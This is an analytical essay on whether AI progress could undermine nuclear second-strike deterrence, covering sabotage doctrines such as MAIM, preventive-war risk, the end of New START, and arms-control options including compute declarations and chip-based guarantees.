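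*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives reasons to doubt these forecasts. The leader may need to be many steps ahead before its advantage becomes decisive, and followers can often catch up more cheaply than the leader can advance. Followers can also steal the leader's models. Observers generally place the big AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, which is not enough to keep out a determined foreign government. A stolen model would help only a country with the computers and skills to use it, so theft would protect China better than Russia.

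### Why Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to last

Even with a long lead in AI, a state would need its attack to work the first time. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, wrote about this for *Foreign Affairs* and discussed it in an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. They list the same three ways to defeat a second strike as Ellison and colleagues: a "splendid first strike" that destroys all of the rival's weapons, an attack on its command networks, and missile defence. They think AI could help with all three but would probably not end deterrence.

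One reason is that nobody can rehearse such an attack. A navy can't practise sinking every one of a rival's submarines, and testing malicious software on a real nuclear command network could look like the start of a war. The attacker would have to rely on simulations, which are only as good as its knowledge of systems the rival keeps secret. Missile defence has a similar problem, because software needs examples to learn how to tell warheads from decoys. A rival can hide its best decoys, or make them behave differently in tests it knows the Americans are watching.

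The victim may also have ways to retaliate that the attack does not affect. Each British missile submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. Cutting communications with London would not remove those instructions. A perfect missile defence would not stop Russia's Poseidon torpedo.

Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. If the system calculates a 99 per cent chance that a strike would succeed, but there is a one in ten chance that its model omits a countermeasure that would cut the chance to 50 per cent, the overall chance of success is about 94 per cent. If a better system raised the estimate to 99.9 per cent but the same doubt about its model remained, the overall chance would rise by less than one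 percentage point. More computing power doesn't help much when the main doubt is whether the system's model of the situation is correct.

How much certainty an attacker needs is disputed. Most academic theorists hold that if even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons got through, the damage would be so terrible that destroying the other nine-tenths would hardly matter. American policy has long favoured damage limitation, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Under that policy, AI could be valuable even if it didn't make a disarming strike possible. Winter-Levy regards the amount of damage a country would accept as a political question that technology can't settle, and notes that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it alone had nuclear weapons.

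Winter-Levy and Lalwani are less confident that deterrence would survive a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. Deterrence depends on whether threatened states can adapt as fast as the attacker improves. If they fell behind, even for a year or two, they could face what Winter-Levy calls a window of vulnerability. He still expects governments to need time to test new systems and rewrite their plans, but says no one can know how long.

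### Whether a large lead would justify an attack

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, assumes that AI could put the United States years or even decades ahead in military technology. It still concludes that a first strike would probably be possible but too uncertain to be worth the risk.

An attacker that had located a submarine might still have to use many warheads on the surrounding water to be sure of hitting it, which would be especially hard for China with its smaller arsenal. An attack on command posts would probably delay retaliation without preventing it. The essay estimates that a defender would need more than 1,600 orbital interceptors to be sure of stopping a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. Even President Trump's optimistic schedule for Golden Dome was three years, which would give a rival time to build more warheads or sabotage the project.

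The essay takes a first strike backed by missile defence more seriously. Pimpale's plan also relies on this combination, so the disagreement is mainly about whether a government could be sure enough that it would work to use it.

A country with a large lead could also try to avoid a nuclear war by making a series of demands, each too small to justify nuclear retaliation, while using propaganda and economic pressure to weaken its rival. It would be difficult to know when to stop. Leaders respond to threats to their own survival, to domestic politics and to insults, and a rival leader might treat a minor demand as intolerable.

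The essay reaches different verdicts for different countries.

| Target | Could a large American lead undermine its deterrent? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| China | Probably not | It has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces |
| Russia | Perhaps, over a long period | It has a large and varied arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI |
| Smaller nuclear states | More easily | They have fewer warheads, less varied forces and more dependence on other countries |

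On this account, nuclear weapons give a country time, which helps only if it can use that time to develop AI. The argument is weakest for Russia, because a country can fall very far behind a rival and still have working missiles. It relies on the example of the Soviet Union, which collapsed partly under the cost of competing with a richer rival. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic resources and still have little power to coerce it. Russia's economic decline would undermine its deterrent only if Russia could no longer maintain its forces or the United States found a way to neutralise them.

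### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a government that expects to fall behind in AI would sabotage the leading project rather than wait to see whether its lead proves decisive. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and think that sole control of it could give one state a "strategic monopoly" on power. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that made an aggressive bid for dominance would expect its rivals to disable its project.

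The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction, but MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack. This makes MAIM closer to deterrence by denial. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later defence of the idea, argues that the threat is realistic because data centres are huge, expensive and too hot to bury easily, laboratories have poor security, and only a few suppliers can make the best chips. It adds that a rival has strong reasons to exploit these weaknesses, since it could not trust any promise about how the winner would behave.

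In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy breaks the argument into three steps and estimates how likely each is if the previous ones hold. Delaney uses the case of an American lead over China.

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
| China responds with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
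| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |
| All three happen | About 25% |

The same estimates imply a 17 per cent chance that China carries out the sabotage and the United States does not back down. That most dangerous outcome is only somewhat less likely than success. The figures are one researcher's judgement. Delaney notes that the steps affect one another, because China is less likely to act if it expects a fierce response.

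Critics have concentrated on the threshold for sabotage, since nobody has agreed where it should be. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human help. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this threshold comes very late and that a country could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. For example, if AI leads 26 per cent of a company's research, up from less than 1 per cent six months earlier (Anthropic's figures), a rival could decide to act at 50, 80 or 100 per cent, and has no obvious reason to choose one over another.

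Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has taken down the American power grid. This is a reasonable point about thresholds, but a breakthrough in an AI laboratory is harder to notice than a power grid failure, and a rival may miss it.

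AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) develops this objection. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which are hard to observe. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials were surprised by how much it had achieved with limited resources. A government might miss a real breakthrough, or might wrongly conclude that a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service was close to superintelligence. Spying to reduce the uncertainty could make matters worse, because an agent sent to monitor a laboratory can also steal its methods.

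Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept them. MIRI calls this circular because a state would need inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but would have to make a convincing threat first to get them.

Sabotage might also fail to stop the project. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can restart from a saved copy after an attack. If the computers are in many places and belong to different organisations, an attack is likely to miss some of them. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the work but never stopped it. A state that expects to gain world dominance may not be deterred by a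 delay.

The most powerful AI currently depends on a small number of very large sites, which makes sabotage easier. Hendrycks and Khoja add that spreading out or protecting the computers would take the leader time and money, and would reveal its intentions. But the threat of sabotage gives the leader a reason to prepare for it, and a rival that sees the preparations has a reason to act before they are complete.

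That creates a danger of escalation. Researchers at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that giving up a project would leave a country about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. They also warn that a state might attack too early on poor intelligence. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where an attack is an unmistakable signal to respond. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. Neither of those countries has nuclear weapons, and a missile strike on a data centre in the United States or China would be much more dangerous.

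Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race for superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They want states to agree on a ladder of responses, starting with minor disruption, so that each side has a chance to back down. They are probably right that governments would consider sabotage anyway, but a government that believed its rival was weeks from permanent dominance might not keep to the milder responses.

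### How fear of a future lead could cause a war

States may react long before anyone has a superintelligence or a working missile shield. If a rival could gain the ability to disarm them within two to five years, and new submarines or silos take about as long to build, states have to start building before they know whether the forecast is correct. Pimpale expects them to enlarge their arsenals, rely more on launch on warning, threaten one another's satellites and target the industries that produce AI and its chips. The leading country would see only that its rivals were becoming more dangerous, and could cite this as a reason to speed up its AI development.

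Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that the mere impression that a rival can locate nuclear weapons might be enough to undermine deterrence, even if it is wrong. China, for example, had to plan for American space-based radar that Congress had refused to fund. With AI, planners would have even less information, because they would have to guess what machines might invent.

A frightened state could also launch a preventive attack, which is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, even if the rival is not about to strike. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what would push leaders towards such an attack if they thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks, would transform the balance of power. The newsletter Import AI concluded from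 their research that war becomes more likely if leaders believe in powerful AI, so warning them about it could increase the danger.

Suppose a government rates the harm of being disarmed at 100 and sees a 20 per cent chance of it. If an attack on the rival's AI industry would halve that chance, it would reduce the expected harm by 10. If the attack also carried a 15 per cent chance of an equally harmful nuclear war, it would add 15, and the government should hold back. If the government put the chance of being disarmed at 40 per cent, the attack would reduce the expected harm by 20 and would look like the better choice. The decision depends on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* observes that such uncertainty could make preventive action more tempting, or could discourage leaders from taking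 a great risk to avoid a danger they can't define.

The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting. A government loses little by gathering more evidence if it can watch its rival's progress and still has time to add submarines or decoys. It has much more reason to attack early if it expects no warning or thinks the rival will soon be able to protect its data centres.

Public discussion of such attacks may add to the fear. CNAS, a Washington think tank, recommends in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into useful and affordable capabilities. Chinese planners would probably pay more attention to the proposed exercise than to the argument about dominance.

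Some strategists would reduce the incentive to attack a rival that leads in AI by making its lead less threatening. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to withstand the arrival of advanced AI, whoever develops it first, rather than concentrate on winning the race or slowing it down. A country that can protect its retaliatory forces and computer networks during a few years of inferiority has less need to stop its rival by force.

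A state would have reason to fear being disarmed if a rival's lead in AI lasted longer than it takes to build and deploy weapons, and if that lead was making hardware cheaper as well as speeding up research. Factories producing thousands of interceptors, or a trial in which a navy tracked its own submarines continuously for months, would be stronger evidence of this threat than any test of an AI model. By late 2026, the companies competing to build Golden Dome's orbital interceptors had passed only ground tests. A breakthrough in software for existing sensors would be harder to detect, so the absence of visible preparations is only partly reassuring.

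Russia has more reason to worry than China, because it would have to rely on foreign or outdated models to develop countermeasures. It also has less to lose from a halt to AI development. Delaney thinks this may make Russia more willing than China to sabotage the leading projects. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country in Russia's position might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models.

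## Agreements that could ease the security dilemma

Russia, or any other state falling behind in AI, would have less reason to turn to sabotage or war if an agreement protected its ability to retaliate. Governments have managed to limit some weapons but not others, and success depends largely on how easily each side can check what the other is doing.

### Vaynman and Volpe on why some technologies resist arms control

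In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, so dual use alone can't explain why some negotiations fail and others succeed. They explain the difference by two properties of the technology.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. A battleship looks nothing like a freighter, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also make material for bombs. The more alike the two uses look, the more closely inspectors have to examine them.

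Inspections reveal more when a technology is more integrated, meaning more widely used across a country's armed forces and economy. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about the country's other weapons, but inspectors at a drone factory might discover weaknesses in many kinds of military drone, along with trade secrets.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects: long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreements with limited inspections or none: warships, aircraft |
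| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreements with intrusive inspections: nuclear materials | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since 1970 |

Vaynman and Volpe divided the history of 24 technologies into 29 cases. They judge that 23 strongly support the theory and none contradicts it. This assessment is a little generous, since they count motor vehicles as strong support without recording any attempt to negotiate limits on them. The only treaty they found in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

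Missiles in silos are easier to control than long-range rockets once were. When the superpowers discussed a missile freeze in 1964, the Soviet Union was using the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, and it refused a US request to inspect both. By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union had put its missiles in hardened silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centres. American intelligence could now tell them apart, so the United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on their first limits. Other scholars credit better spy satellites. Both changes probably helped, but better satellite images are of limited use if missiles and space rockets look the same.

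Outsiders have counted China's new silos in commercial satellite images. The images don't show how many warheads each missile carries, so verifying a limit on warheads would require inspectors. But the inspectors would learn little about the rest of China's forces or economy.

AI was not among the 24 technologies, but Vaynman and Volpe expect it to fall in the dead zone. Software that picks out whale calls from ocean noise may also help find submarines, and the data centre that trained it may serve both companies and the army.

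In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, is more hopeful about monitoring computers than software. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide. Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance. Inspectors could compare the declarations with chip inventories and records of use. But the inspectors would also learn how quickly the other country could mobilise its computers and which sites did secret work. AI would help them infer more from the same records, perhaps years later. A government that feared this would hand over less data, and its rival would then demand more access.

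A limit based on computing power would also go out of date. If better methods halved the computing needed every year, then after three years a run just under the limit would achieve what once took eight times as much computing. Daley therefore sees declarations as a source of warning, not a cap on what AI can do.

Even with better instruments, states would still have to agree on how much doubt about compliance is acceptable. In the 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

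### The end of New START

New START covered weapons that are relatively easy to monitor, but it still expired on 5 February 2026. According to *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026), this left the two largest nuclear arsenals without limits for the first time in more than half a century. The treaty had reassured the United States and Russia that neither was adding hundreds of deployed warheads. It allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, but these stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia then suspended its participation in 2023, so the treaty had lost much of its value before it expired.

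President Putin had offered to keep to New START's main limits while the two countries negotiated a replacement. President Trump refused, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that included China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months ended in August, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue between the two governments (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) quotes the Kremlin's spokesman making the same complaint in late September.

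On 19 November Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, without setting a date. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that China has consistently rejected three-way talks on cuts because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. The three countries, with Britain and France, had used the same words about nuclear war in January 2022, 52 days before Russia invaded Ukraine.

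Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, proposes that all five countries freeze the size of their nuclear forces and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles and bombers. Satellites could check much of the freeze, because new silos and submarines are hard to hide, but the promise about warheads would require inspections or trust. China would probably object that a freeze would keep it permanently behind the United States and Russia. If China is expanding its forces because it doubts that its missiles would survive a first strike, it would have to stop before it felt safe. The freeze would also not limit the growth of Golden Dome.

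### Keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was meant to reassure each country that a fault in the other's software could not start a nuclear war by itself. It does not protect either country's weapons from a first strike.

Neither government can check whether the other is keeping its promise of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, because an inspection thorough enough to find out would also reveal how to attack the command system. The word "control" is also vague. An officer with two minutes to approve a computer's recommendation is formally in control, and the Soviet Dead Hand system might have met the standard because an officer could still refuse to fire. The pledge is still useful because leaders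 have their own reasons for not wanting a machine to make the decision, and the pledge gives them an argument against advisers who propose automation.

In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution adopted on 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly went further and demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, not just of the final decision. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) gives the earlier committee vote as 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear weapons state opposed the resolution or abstained. The states that would have to carry it out have therefore not accepted it, and the Assembly cannot force them to.

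The United States voted against it. Along with Russia, it also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation's warning that the broader text could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". In November 2026, separate UN talks on autonomous weapons ended without a firm commitment to restrict them, according to AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). After the Shenzhen summit, Trump said he and Xi agreed that AI guardrails were good, which is much less specific than what Biden and Xi had agreed.

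### A promise not to hack nuclear command systems

Some arms control specialists want nuclear powers to promise not to break into one another's nuclear command systems. Such a promise would reassure a government that its warning data was genuine and that its orders would reach its crews. It would have to cover spying as well as sabotage, because the victim often can't tell them apart.

Each country could check compliance by searching its own networks, without foreign inspectors. But a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence of compliance. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival has broken in, and its searches detect 30 per cent of intruders. After a clean search, it should still put the chance at 41 per cent. If it did find an intruder, it might not know which country was responsible.

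The countries would also need to agree on which systems the promise covered. Many networks carry both nuclear and conventional orders, so the promise could also protect a rival's conventional forces in a war. Listing only the nuclear parts would help an attacker find them.

Intelligence agencies and military planners would probably object to a ban on hacking nuclear command systems, because they would lose a way to see an attack being prepared and to stop it. Even Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START and a strong supporter of talks, lists interfering with an enemy's command systems as a possible way to defend nuclear forces. Vaynman and Volpe found that governments had considered limits on cyber weapons but had agreed on none by 2020. Since then, no nuclear power has publicly accepted a ban on hacking nuclear command.

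### Limits on tracking submarines and mobile missiles

Gottemoeller proposed three kinds of agreement in *The Standstill Conundrum* to protect the forces that states keep for retaliation.

| Proposal | What it would reassure a rival about | How the rival could check |
|---|---|---|
| A promise not to target these forces | Its submarines and mobile missiles would not be the first things attacked | Hardly at all, because crews can change a missile's target within minutes |
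| Exchanges of information, talks about survivability and secure links between leaders | Unusual activity is not preparation for a strike | By comparing the information with its own intelligence |
| Limits on weapons and tracking technology | The other side lacks the means to find and destroy everything | By counting satellites, ships and missiles, but not software |

A limit on radar satellites could make mobile launchers much harder to track. If it kept passes 90 minutes apart instead of five, the area a launcher could reach between passes would be more than 300 times as large. But the limit would have to cover commercial satellites, whose owners and customers would object, and armed forces also want radar satellites for conventional war.

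The superpowers met a similar problem in three attempts to ban anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Reagan administration concluded that inspections thorough enough to settle such questions would reveal too many secrets.

Gottemoeller also suggests extending the old rule that neither side interferes with the satellites that monitor treaties. This would make missiles easier to count, but it would also protect satellites that might track them in a crisis.

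A country could promise to keep its attack submarines out of a rival's home waters. The rival could look for intruders with its own seabed sensors, so neither side would have to reveal where its missile submarines were. The United States would probably resist such a promise because it would give Chinese and Russian attack submarines a refuge in wartime.

Gottemoeller admits that the history of technology control "is not encouraging", but she is hopeful because she expects all the major nuclear powers to lose the ability to hide their forces at about the same time, which would give them a common interest in restraint. That interest would be weaker if one country could find its rivals' forces years before they could find its own, or if hiding remained as easy as the studies of mobile missiles and submarines suggest. The major powers have no agreement in force that uses any of her three proposals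 to protect these forces. The dialogue promised in Shenzhen would be an obvious place to raise them.

### Guarantees built into AI chips

A state's AI research could threaten a rival's deterrent before the state deployed any new satellites that the rival could count. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine a way for states to offer assurances about the research itself. Each advanced AI chip would have a second processor, inside a tamper-resistant case, that could confirm, for example, that a training run had stayed below an agreed size without revealing the data or the model. It could also block forbidden uses and disable the chip if someone tampered with it. If this worked, states could check compliance without exposing the secrets that Vaynman and Volpe expect them to protect.

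Aarne and Petrie describe two kinds of promise. The first would preserve the balance of power by preventing any country from getting too far ahead in AI. States might cap their computing power, share their best models, or give one another a veto over new training runs. The second would let the leading country advance but commit it not to develop technology that would undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents.

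Rivals would first have to trust the chips. One solution is to put two guard processors on each chip, one made by each side, and lock the chip if the processors disagree. Inspectors could also watch the factories and take apart one finished device in 1,000. If a cheat slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. With 100 altered devices, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. Random testing is therefore much better at preventing the secret training of a large model, which takes many chips, than the smuggling of a finished model, which might take a single altered device.

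A promise to leave a rival's deterrent alone is much harder to verify than a promise to preserve the balance of power, because a chip can more easily measure how much computing it does than what the computing is for. States could limit known threats such as missile defences without special chips, as they did in 1972. But Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states might have to monitor a country's entire research system to rule out threats that nobody has thought of yet. By the time such a threat appeared, the weaker country might have fallen too far behind to bargain, so it would prefer a promise to preserve the balance of power. The leader would much rather promise to leave its rival's deterrent alone.

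The scheme remains a proposal. Governments would need a design that rival states trust, an international body to oversee production, and a way to account for the powerful chips already in use. Daley thinks no one has yet shown that any such monitoring could withstand a determined state.

### Whether the leader would sign

Pimpale raises a more basic objection. A treaty could in principle limit satellite constellations, missile interceptors or the computing power used for military research, but the country with the better AI would give up an advantage and only its rival would gain. He argues that arms control has worked only where both sides bore similar burdens.

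Those who favour agreements reply that a lead also brings dangers. Pimpale himself expects a country that is falling behind to consider sabotage or even attacks on data centres. Aarne and Petrie argue that a credible promise could remove the motive for such attacks while letting the leader keep most of the benefits of AI. A frightened rival may also keep its missiles ready to launch on warning. If doing so carried a 0.5 per cent chance of a mistaken launch each year, the leader would face a risk of about 5 per cent over a decade.

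West Germany's acceptance of nuclear inspections gives the reply some historical support. In 1967 its officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal industrial secrets. But Vaynman and Volpe found that these officials also thought inspections would give Moscow less reason to attack, by showing that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb. However, West Germany was far weaker than the Soviet Union, and a country that expected to dominate the world might take more risks.

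Pimpale's objection is therefore strongest against a treaty that would require the leader to give up its lead, and weaker against agreements that would require it to give up little, such as advance warning of large training runs or a ban on hacking nuclear command. Daley thinks even advance warning is plausible only while neither country is confident that a temporary lead would become permanent. If he is right, these agreements will be easiest to reach before one country pulls far ahead.

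### What a state can do alone

A threatened government can make its forces safer without an agreement with its rival. Suppose it has 100 missile launchers and expects 10 to survive an attack. It could double that number by building another 100 launchers, but it would then have twice as many to use in a first strike. If it instead used tunnels, decoys and camouflage to cut each launcher's chance of destruction from 90 to 80 per cent, it could expect 20 of the original 100 to survive, and its rival would face no additional missiles.

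Other measures work in the same way, including seabed sensors in home waters, quarantine for submarine crews, and separate software for different parts of the force. Gottemoeller adds electronic countermeasures and weapons that still work when damaged. She cautions that no defence is impenetrable, but some weapons would probably survive an attack, and that may be enough to deter one.

Hiding launchers can alarm a rival that no longer knows how many there are. A government can reduce that alarm by disclosing the total while keeping the locations secret, for example by letting satellites see new launchers as they leave the factory. It can also invite foreign officers to watch exercises. If one government refuses formal talks, the other can still try lower-level contacts between military staffs or unofficial experts.

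Governments can also make the purpose of their equipment easier to recognise. The Soviet Union did this, probably unintentionally, when it moved its missiles into silos. Governments could also put nuclear warning sensors on separate satellites from those used for conventional operations. This would be expensive, but it would make an attack on the conventional satellites less alarming.

A country whose submarines are secure can also stop relying on launch on warning. Its rival could not confirm the change, but would be safer from a mistaken launch whether or not it believed the change was real.
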